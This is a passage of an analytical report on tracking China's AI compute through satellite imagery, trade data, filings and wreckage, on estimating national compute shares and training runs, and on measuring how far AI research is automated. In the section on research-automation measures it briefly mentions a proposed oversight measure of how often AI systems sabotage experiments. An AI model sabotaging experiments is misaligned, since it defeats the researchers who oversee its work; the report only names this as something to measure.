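The step from cooling units to power is probably the largest source of error. According to manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity can be as much as double or as little as half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90 percent of the estimates would fall within a factor of about 1.5. The published interval is wider, roughly a factor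 of 2 either way, so the other steps must add considerable uncertainty. One likely source is the occupancy rate, which describes a whole district and may not match Huawei's buildings. If those buildings were full, the estimate would rise to about 107,000, and if they were half full, it would fall to about 53,000.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause far larger errors. Epoch AI once applied its formula for cooling towers to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

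Total chip sales provide a cross-check. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Assuming a four-month lag between sale and use, those are the chips that could have been in use anywhere by August, and Horinger would have had about 11 percent of them. That share is believable for one of the country's largest sites, whereas a result of two million chips would have been a sign of a mistake. The check is loose, because an estimate three times as high would still have used only a third of the stock. It is also not fully independent, because the same sales estimates determined the chip mix.

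Some conclusions hold despite the error. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times Horinger's compute, and Horinger would have only an eighth as much even at 141,000 H100-equivalents, the upper edge of today's interval. Change over time is harder to judge, because 141,000 is also Epoch AI's projection for early 2028. An analyst can still be fairly confident that Horinger will grow, since an error in the cooling model would raise or lower both figures together. The building responsible for the last part of that growth was visibly under construction in August 2026, which gives analysts about eighteen months' warning before Epoch AI expects it to open.

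Images from above don't show what the chips are used for. A building that trains a model for the army would look the same as one that runs a shopping assistant. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves a diverse set of users, and Huawei's documents describe servers for both training large models and running them. Some military models also need very little hardware. In *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, Shilov (2026) reports on one trained by Chang Guang. The firm later sold a satellite to Iran, which used it to target American bases. Counting cooling towers would not reveal 16 chips, which would fit in a cupboard.

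### Customs records

A shipment between two countries should appear in the records of both. When the totals disagree, someone may have mislabelled the goods on one side.

Juniewicz applied this test for Epoch AI in September 2026 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. For 2024 and 2025 together, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and Malaysia, under American pressure, began requiring permits to ship them in 2025. Smugglers therefore have a strong reason to deceive Malaysian officials and much less reason to deceive Chinese ones, which would make Malaysia's figure lower than China's.

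Legitimate trade can also produce gaps between two countries' figures. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods and exporting countries usually do not, but this adds too little to explain a sixfold difference. A more serious possibility is that the servers only passed through Malaysia, so China counted them as Malaysian while Malaysia did not count them as its own exports. Some might also have contained unrestricted processors. Juniewicz's wording, "consistent with", therefore seems about right.

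Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) gives direct evidence of mislabelling. It describes servers that arrived from one Asian country, falsely declared as electric components, and were bound for another.

National totals cannot identify the buyers, so investigators use commercial databases that list individual shipments. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) traced six shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. That value is less than 0.5% of the gap in the Malaysian data. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents and considers its figures almost certainly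 too low.

The two approaches are therefore complementary, since a trade gap can suggest the size of a flow and shipment records can show who received part of it. Both fail if smugglers also mislabel the goods on the Chinese side, so a shrinking gap might mean that smuggling has fallen or that smugglers have become better at hiding it. Customs data also miss compute that never crosses a border. Epoch AI notes that current American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in foreign data centres, and its estimate of total smuggling, which belongs with the national count, excludes that compute.

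### Filings, notices, journals and job advertisements

Company filings help establish who is behind a purchase. Registers of directors and shareholders can connect an unknown importer to a parent company, though the trail often ends at a holding company in a secretive jurisdiction. C4ADS used this method to investigate Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. It found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, which justifies little beyond further investigation.

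Filings and announcements also describe plans, which are easy to miscount as finished buildings. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) counts 856 organisations involved in China's AI data centres and more than 750 exaflops (a measure of computing speed) of projected capacity. After Ajman, an analyst should want photographs before treating that capacity as real. Strider also sells intelligence to companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

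Procurement notices are more specific, because a buyer has to tell bidders what it wants. C4ADS searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The chips were part of multimillion-dollar contracts, so a search by contract title would have missed them. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Chinese military notices can be equally specific, and this report discusses findings from them later, alongside defence budgets.

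The main weakness of procurement notices is that the buyer can stop publishing them. China has closed some procurement sites to foreign visitors, and the most sensitive purchases are never posted publicly. A fall in the number of notices about drone software, for example, might mean that the army is buying less, that it has classified the programme, or that the site has blocked the analyst's internet address. Anyone using notices as an indicator should therefore save copies and record which sites were open on which dates.

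Military journals can show when an idea appeared and what officers think is wrong with their own forces, but they are poor evidence of what units do. An article about swarms that find their own targets may be a proposal by an academic who has never commanded a unit, and the idea may be borrowed from American writing. Complaints deserve more weight than claims of success, because an officer who writes that brigades leave their new command software switched off gains little by making it up.

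Patents and job advertisements can reveal work at an earlier stage. A patent application names the inventors and their employer and explains the invention in detail, but it is usually published about eighteen months after filing, and states keep sensitive military inventions secret. Many patented inventions never become products. Job advertisements appear much sooner. If a shipyard that has never built unmanned boats advertises for ten autonomous navigation engineers, it has probably started a project or hopes to win one, but the advertisement doesn't show which, or whether anyone took the jobs.

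### Wreckage

Weapons recovered from battlefields provide evidence that doesn't depend on what defense ministries choose to publish. Investigators open a crashed drone or missile, photograph the circuit boards, and read the maker's name and part number on each chip. They can then trace the suppliers and sometimes work out what the weapon could do without a human operator.

In *Drones*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, Tollast (2025) used chip markings to study where drone makers get their parts. He cites a finding by Ukraine's defence ministry that Russia's Molniya drone uses the STM32F405 processor. The same processor is common in FPV drones, the small, cheap attack drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, which suggests that the Molniya draws on the same mass market for parts. The processor mainly keeps an aircraft stable, so its presence is not a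 sign of advanced AI. A chip powerful enough to recognise vehicles in video would be a better indicator of autonomy, but investigators would still need to recover the software to know how the drone used it.

Markings also have limits. Tollast found that many chip datasheets do not give the country of manufacture, so an analyst may know the brand but not which country's factory a blockade would have to cut off. The sample is also skewed, because investigators mostly see weapons that crashed or that defenders shot down. Wreckage is available only once a weapon is in use, so before any war over Taiwan, analysts can learn from it what China has sold to others but little about what it has kept for itself.

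### Grading a source

Intelligence services commonly grade the source and the claim separately, since a reliable source can pass on a mistake. In the Admiralty system, which began in the British navy, a letter from A to E rates the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 5 rates how likely the claim is to be true, given the other evidence. An F means the source's reliability can't be judged, and a 6 means the same for the claim's likelihood. An analyst might grade some of the evidence above as follows.

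| Evidence | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite image of moving fans at Horinger | A2 | Other analysts can buy and check the image; finished buildings and parked cars fit the same reading |
| Local government notice that a fourth building is complete | B2 | Officials publish such notices routinely; August images showed little work left |
| Malaysian and Chinese trade totals as evidence of smuggling | B3 | Both governments compile them, but goods in transit could also cause the gap |
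| Khazna's claim that its steel structures were complete | C5 | Its earlier claim to have broken ground was accurate; an image contradicts this one |

The grades should go into the watch list beside the indicator, so that a later reader can see how firm each entry was.

A sensible rule is to record an indicator as crossed only when two different kinds of evidence support it and at least one is graded B2 or better. The analyst should also check whether a single lie or mistake could have produced both. Three newspapers that repeat one Khazna press release fail this test and count as one source. The Horinger images and the local government notice pass it, because a false notice would not have cleared the construction machinery from the site. For the trade gap, the university purchases that C4ADS found are a second kind of evidence that restricted chips reach China, but the $3 billion figure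 still depends on the trade data alone.

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only if the signs are independent. Suppose again that a breakout has a 5 percent prior probability and that two signs each have a ratio of 4. If the signs are independent, the ratios multiply to 16 and the probability rises to about 46 percent. If the second merely repeats the first, the probability is about 17 percent, the same as with one sign. Epoch AI guards against a similar error, circular reasoning. It uses data centres to estimate how many chips some companies own, and chip ownership to estimate what is inside other data centres, so it leaves out the overlapping figures.

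A warning office may not have time to wait for a second kind of evidence. The rule should therefore apply only to what the office reports as established, and a single B2 source is enough to order another satellite image.

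## Counting national compute and training runs

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 to 21 percent. Epoch AI gives just over 5 percent in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), about 10 percent in *Geopolitics of AI*, and 15 percent in its list of chip clusters, which matches Segal's figures. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave the highest estimate, telling a conference in September 2026 that China had 21 percent of global computing capacity and the United States 46 percent (Li, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, 2026).

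The four figures measure different things, so plotting them by date would show China's share falling by two-thirds during 2025 and then quadrupling by the following autumn, although neither change happened.

| China | United States | What the figure counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% (five largest cloud and internet companies) | Chips from five big designers, by nationality of owner, end of 2025 | Smuggled chips, chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, smaller Chinese designers |
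| 10% | 72% | Chips by country of destination since 2022, including China's own production | Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad |
| 15% | About 75% | Known clusters, by location, May 2025 | Clusters that nobody has identified |
| 21% | 46% | "Computing capacity", September 2026 | Unclear, since Wu gave no definition |

### From 5 percent to 15

The 5 percent figure is based on chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses company accounts, typical prices and analysts' reports to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered. It then converts these to H100-equivalents and divides them among owners. For most of the sales estimates, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Chips count towards their owner's total, so if OpenAI trains a model in a Microsoft data centre, the chips it uses count towards Microsoft's total.

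The 10 percent figure for China's share of AI computing performance is based on customs records. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into a usable part, and the records show where they go next. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, adds that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number. With 18 percent of the chips and 10 percent of the performance, China's average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

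Adding up the components below accounts for most of the gap between the two figures. Most of the components come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which the newsletter ChinaTalk tries to count every chip available to Chinese firms. The smuggling figure comes from Epoch AI. The world total is about 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Component | Millions of H100-equivalents | Running total | Share of world |
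|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD, plus Huawei's chips | 1.16 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 | 1.82 | 9% |
| Chips from smaller Chinese designers | 0.20 | 2.02 | 10% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 | 3.05 | 15% |

The top row is close to Epoch AI's ownership figure, which covers the same chips. The import count probably captures much of the smuggling, as the gap in the Malaysian trade data suggests. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data on 30 April 2026 (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). Comparing downloads from before and after that date would show a rise not caused by new shipments, so a watch list should record the dataset version alongside each number.

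ChinaTalk uses a lower smuggling estimate and arrives at 2.8 million, with a 90 percent interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Its analysts also estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and got nearly the same answer. They still claim only to be right within an order of magnitude.

The bottom row matches the 15 percent for clusters by coincidence. The cluster list records individual sites by location and includes planned and rumoured ones, each labelled by certainty. One planned campus in Abu Dhabi is listed at 20 million H100-equivalents, about as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025, so an analyst has to filter out the plans before adding up the entries. Federal Reserve staff read the Chinese entries as a lower bound, but the list misses American clusters too, so China's true share could be above or below 15 percent, depending on which country has more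 of its compute missing.

### The Chinese figures

Wu's 21 percent may include more than AI chips, because the Chinese term for computing power usually also covers ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers. The news site 环球网 reported a national total of 280 exaflops at the end of 2024 (an exaflop is 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second), of which AI computing supplied 90. If Wu used the broad measure, his figure mostly describes non-AI computing.

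China also publishes totals for AI computing alone, but the series appears to have a break. *2026世界计算大会发布中国算力发展十大趋势* (王, 2026) reports a state research institute's figure of 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year. This implies about 1,050 exaflops in September 2025. China's AI compute would have had to grow almost twelvefold in nine months to reach that level from 90 exaflops at the end of 2024.

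A change of definition is much more likely. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic raises the total even if no chips are added. The latest figure equals about 2.6 million H100-equivalents if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or about 1.3 million if it refers to 8-bit. The components above imply that roughly 2 million were inside China about nine months earlier, so the official total is at least about the right size.

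### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

Epoch AI combines two approaches to estimate how many AI chips have been diverted to China. The first starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted from legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI reduces this number to account for false allegations and failed deliveries, then scales it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of grey-market dealers in China, between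 about 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, from 200 to 12,000. Adding an allowance for sales that bypass dealers gives about 700,000.

The agreement is encouraging, but the two approaches share some evidence, and the first relies heavily on two cases. Alleged diversions involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore company Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the 282,000. The detection rate is also close to a guess. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 percent of the smuggling is hidden. If 300,000 H100-equivalents are visible, the total is 600,000 if 50 percent is hidden and 3 million if 90 percent is.

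More recent evidence points towards the upper half of Epoch AI's range. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the building's power, so this is at least 1.1 million H100-equivalents, although the total may include chips that arrived in 2026. The paper also puts the average value of servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia at $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers.

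The same analysts find that China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Goods that pass through a third place explain part of the gap, because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them.

Rented chips are the biggest unknown because cloud companies do not publish how much of their compute goes to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk estimates about 1 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* concludes only that the figure lies between 670,000 and an upper bound of about 9 million, which is nearly half of the world's supply.

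Analysts should probably include rented chips when measuring a commercial race and mostly exclude them when measuring a military one. A Chinese company can train a commercial model in a Malaysian data centre, but the Chinese army would be unwise to run secret work on machines whose owner could inspect them or switch them off. The supply of rented chips may also shrink. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

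### How fast a share goes stale

In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson calculates that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI finds that growth in the capacity added each quarter slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. It also finds that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

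At such rates, a country's share of the world's compute can fall even while it builds quickly. Suppose it has 10 percent of the world's compute and doubles its stock every year, while the world's stock grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, the latest annual figure in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Its share drops to 7.7 percent after one year and 5.9 percent after two, although its stock has quadrupled. If a military task needs a fixed amount of compute, the country has moved closer to being able to do it. A watch list should therefore track both the absolute stock and the share.

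A single policy decision can also change a country's compute count substantially. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences to sell China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit up to a million of them. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so a million would increase the compute inside China by half. Beijing has been reluctant to let them in. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland. An ownership count might already include those chips, but a count of working data centres would not.

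Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It expects the American figure to be about 7 times the Chinese one in 2027 if the United States bargains with China, or 12 times if it strictly enforces its export controls. By 2030 the ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 17, depending largely on how many chips China can make.

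### Huawei against Nvidia

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's roughly 6 million. Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300. Huawei therefore produces 1/28 as much compute as Nvidia, which the paper rounds to 1/25. The Ascend 950 also rates lower against an H100 than the older 910Cs at Horinger do, so Huawei's chip shipments are a poor guide to its compute.

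The Institute for Progress has a lower estimate, reported by the Hudson Institute, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or about 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States. Somala and Bye's numbers work out to about 214,000 for Huawei. The two groups disagree mainly about Huawei's output, but both put it at a tiny fraction of America's.

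Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. American export controls deny its manufacturer, SMIC, the machines that print the densest circuits, and China probably won't have its own before then. Huawei plans to compensate with bigger chips and with systems that link 8,192 of them, though communication slows as more chips share data. Memory is also a constraint, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot buy memory abroad.

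Those two bottlenecks are better early indicators than Huawei's product launches. If a Chinese factory began making chips in quantity with a Chinese-made machine for printing the densest circuits, or a Chinese firm began mass-producing the fast memory that AI chips need, the forecast would be out of date well before the resulting chips reached a data centre.

### The size of a training run

Analysts can estimate the largest model that a data centre could train with a short formula:

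operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. For the three working buildings at Horinger, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 40 percent utilisation and 90 days of training (7.776 million seconds), the sum is

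81,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The uncertainty in the chip estimate gives a range of 1.1 to 4.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit, the same chips could perform up to twice as many operations. The calculation also assumes that every chip is used to train a single model for three months, which is unlikely if the campus has many customers.

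The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Horinger would need about six months to match it. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. (*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1 times a year since 2010 for a wider set of models.) If the fivefold trend has continued, the largest runs now use around 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and Horinger would need almost five years to complete one.

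When a developer publishes a model's design, analysts can also estimate the same quantity from that design. For each token (a piece of text) in the training data, training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model). A model that uses a trillion parameters at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about the same as the run at Horinger.

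Comparing the two results can itself provide an indicator. If a Chinese laboratory released a model whose published design implied ten times as many training operations as its known chips could have performed, the laboratory either had uncounted chips or had exaggerated the training run. This evidence is available only after training has finished, and a laboratory working for the army might never publish the design.

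### Does commercial compute make military power?

One reason to treat national compute as a proxy for military power is that an owner can reassign chips in a day. A country with a large commercial stock of chips therefore has a reserve if its government can order private companies to hand them over. Crawford notes that the US government justified its export controls by citing military planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and autonomous weapons.

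Some military work uses a lot of compute. A state that wanted to search all the software in an enemy's ports and power stations for flaws could run thousands of AI agents at once. One percent of the compute inside China, about 20,000 H100-equivalents, could run 200,000 such agents if each H100 can run ten, though that number depends heavily on the model. A laboratory with more chips can also try more experiments. Rhodium Group describes an argument, which it attributes to Anthropic and others, that America's lead in compute is most valuable in the months before AI systems can build their own successors. On Aschenbrenner's account, a small lead starts to widen at that point.

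Weapons laboratories use large computers to model explosions and airflow, and many of these programs need 64-bit arithmetic. An H100 is about thirty times slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at 8-bit. Analysts base H100-equivalents on 8-bit speed, so a national total in those units does not measure capacity for these simulations.

Counting in H100-equivalents also understates China's ability to run existing models. Before April 2025 Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American controls. An H20 has only about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, but it has high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at serving a trained model. The H20s count for about 224,000 H100-equivalents in the totals above, and counting them one for one would add nearly 1.3 million more. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's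 capacity for running agents has also grown faster than its compute, rising 4.6 times in a year while compute rose 2.6 times.

Much of what wins battles needs very little compute. The 16 Nvidia A800s that Chang Guang used to train its military-spotting model amount to about five H100-equivalents. The processors in cheap attack drones are less powerful still, and Fortune (2026) reports that Russian cruise missiles contain commodity-level chips. A country with a hundredth of America's compute has more than enough for these purposes and is limited instead by factories, explosives and trained crews.

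Most commercial compute is also already in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that the biggest American companies mainly use their chips to rent to customers, to train and run their own models, and to improve products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI cannot tell which use is the largest. In China, the state institute forecasts that running models for users will account for 85 percent of demand for AI compute by 2030. A government that seized this capacity would take it from banks, hospitals and arms manufacturers that depend on it, so only part of the reserve would be free to use.

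Open models further weaken the link between a state's compute and its AI capability, because a state can download a model without paying for a training run. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American data centres help Chinese models spread, so the country that owns the chips may not be the one whose models people use. Conversely, a Chinese unit can run an American open model on a few dozen smuggled chips.

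National compute is therefore a reasonable proxy for a country's ability to develop the most capable models and to run very large numbers of agents. It is somewhat useful for predicting a sudden cyber capability, but of very little use for predicting a mass of cheap drones. Its value for predicting submarine detection is hard to judge because the attacker also needs data from sensors in the sea. If China's share of compute rose from 10 to 15 percent, an analyst might slightly raise the estimate for a cyber breakout but should not change the one for drones.

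### Signs that compute has moved to military use

The diversion of commercial chips to the military would be much stronger evidence than a growing national total. Since satellite images would hardly show it, these signs would be worth watching for:

- A Chinese cloud company withdraws a large part of its capacity from paying customers for a month or more. An outage, a new export restriction or the company's own training run could have the same effect.
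- Official figures for installed AI compute keep rising while the number of tokens that Chinese models process stops growing.
- One building on a commercial campus gains its own fence, guards and communications line. A bank or a ministry might ask for the same, so the analyst needs to find out who the tenant is.
- A developer stops releasing models although its data centres are still running at full power.
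- A commercial data centre advertises for engineers who already hold military security clearances.

Li reports that China processed 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, and 王 reports more than 500 trillion by the end of June. Use may have more than tripled in three months, or the two officials may have counted differently. An analyst should find out which before treating a later pause as suspicious.

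The withdrawn capacity and the stalled token count would reveal only a large diversion, perhaps a tenth of the national stock. A diversion of 20,000 H100-equivalents, as in the cyber example, is far smaller than the error in any of the national estimates, even though it is about 4,000 times as many as Chang Guang used. An analyst might find it only by watching individual buildings, tenants and job advertisements.

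## Measuring how far AI research is automated

A laboratory can also pull ahead without adding chips if it improves its methods faster than its rivals. AI research automation is the share of AI research and development that AI systems carry out, and the resulting speed-up. Some analysts consider it the earliest sign of a breakout because it could widen a lead in AI long before any weapon changes.

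Suppose an American laboratory is four months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, in line with McCaul's estimate for Mythos. If AI then doubles the American laboratory's pace while the rival's stays the same, its lead grows to 16 months after a year, measured at the rival's pace. If AI raises the pace 3.6 times, the lead grows to about 35 months. These figures hold only if the rival does not automate its own research and cannot copy or steal the leader's results.

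*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration is possible, but disagreed about how likely it is. They thought it might happen in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the new systems began to operate outside it.

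### What could hold research back

Even a very capable automated researcher has to wait for its experiments to finish, and large experiments need thousands of chips for weeks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Whitfill and Wu that compute and intellectual work are complements in such experiments, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. If they are right, China's smaller stock of chips would limit how much its laboratories could speed up, however good their automated researchers became.

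Military uses add a further delay. Toner and colleagues point out that a system able to automate AI research might still need large amounts of data, or lengthy trial and error, to do well in another field. A drone swarm, for example, needs flight trials against real jamming. The delay would probably be shortest for cyber operations, since they depend on writing and testing code, which AI laboratories already automate.

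Computer scientists have a formula for this kind of bottleneck, called Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the total speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If AI does 80 days' worth of a 100-day project ten times faster, that work takes 8 days. The other 20 days' worth still takes 20 days, so the project takes 28 days and the speed-up is 100 ÷ 28, or about 3.6. Even an infinitely fast AI could not raise the speed-up above 5, because those 20 days would remain.

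| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Total speed-up if AI is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |

In the bottom right of the table, where AI is very fast, raising the automated share from 95 to 99 percent triples the pace of research. A survey of researchers might barely show the change, so it could give little warning. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that automating the last task that only people can do could dramatically accelerate progress while hardly changing the measures.

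The share must also be measured in working time, which companies rarely publish. Alphabet has reported that AI generates half of the new code at Google. If writing code took 30 percent of a project's time, and AI wrote half of it instantly, the project would go only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. By the formula, an eightfold speed-up in coding would double the total pace only if coding had taken 57 percent of the time. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) uses a different economic model and concludes that coding agents alone more than double the output of individual researchers at Anthropic.

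The formula's main weakness is that it assumes a fixed list of tasks. In what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model, people keep discovering that progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so the formula overestimates the speedup. It can also underestimate the speedup. If planning takes almost no time, a team can think harder about each experiment and run fewer of them, which shortens the 20 slow days too.

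These disagreements are hard to settle with evidence. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau can both explain away contrary results. When a model is clumsy with a mouse and keyboard, for example, those who expect a plateau see a fundamental limit, while those who expect an explosion blame poor software that developers will soon fix. A new benchmark record may therefore be about equally likely under both views, even if it is strong evidence that AI has improved.

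### What to measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures. Several concern human oversight, such as how often AI systems sabotage experiments. The measures most relevant to the pace of research fall into four groups, and Toner and colleagues' list overlaps with all four groups.

| Group | Examples | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Scores on AI research tasks; compute needed to reach a fixed score | Results for released models |
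| Staff surveys | Researchers' estimates of their own speed-up; AI's part in major decisions | Whatever the company publishes |
| Operational records | How researchers spend their time; what AI systems may do without approval | Almost nothing |
| Spending and staffing | Compute as a share of research spending; how the company divides its compute; number of researchers | Rough estimates from accounts, hiring and staff profiles |

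Capability tests are the best candidates for leading indicators, because a system must be able to do the work before a company can hand it over. Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks on a ladder from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, which full automation would require. Benchmarks for the lower rungs can also mislead. A March 2026 note from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard coding test. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

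A randomised trial comes closer to real work. In a November 2026 pilot, METR asked every participant to speed up the same program for adjusting AI models. It randomly assigned each participant to use either Anthropic's recent Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and allowed eight hours of active human time. Any research group with enough money could run such a trial, but only on released models.

Surveys are inexpensive and can be run regularly, but people are poor judges of their own speed. A new tool can seem more useful than it is, and researchers who grow used to a tool may stop noticing how much it helps. Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. Time-tracking software would be more objective. Chan and colleagues would count it as strong evidence of automation if researchers spent less time writing code and more time directing and checking AI agents.

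The spending measure is simple to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100.

A company that spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80 percent. This share should rise as machines take over work from people, but it also rises if chips become more expensive or the company attempts a larger training run. How the company divides its compute between customers and its own coding and research agents is more informative, because a company that moves chips from customers to its agents probably finds those agents valuable. But this division is among the most sensitive figures a company has, and many developers stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024.

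Outsiders can observe a company's research headcount more easily, but it is harder to interpret because automation might move it in either direction. Automation might lead the company to employ fewer researchers, but until automation is complete, each researcher may become more valuable and the company may hire more.

Chan and colleagues call many of their measures lagging because they detect automation that has already happened. The same measures could still lead fielded military power by a year or more, so a watch list should make clear whether "leading" and "lagging" are relative to automation or to military power.

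### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

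METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

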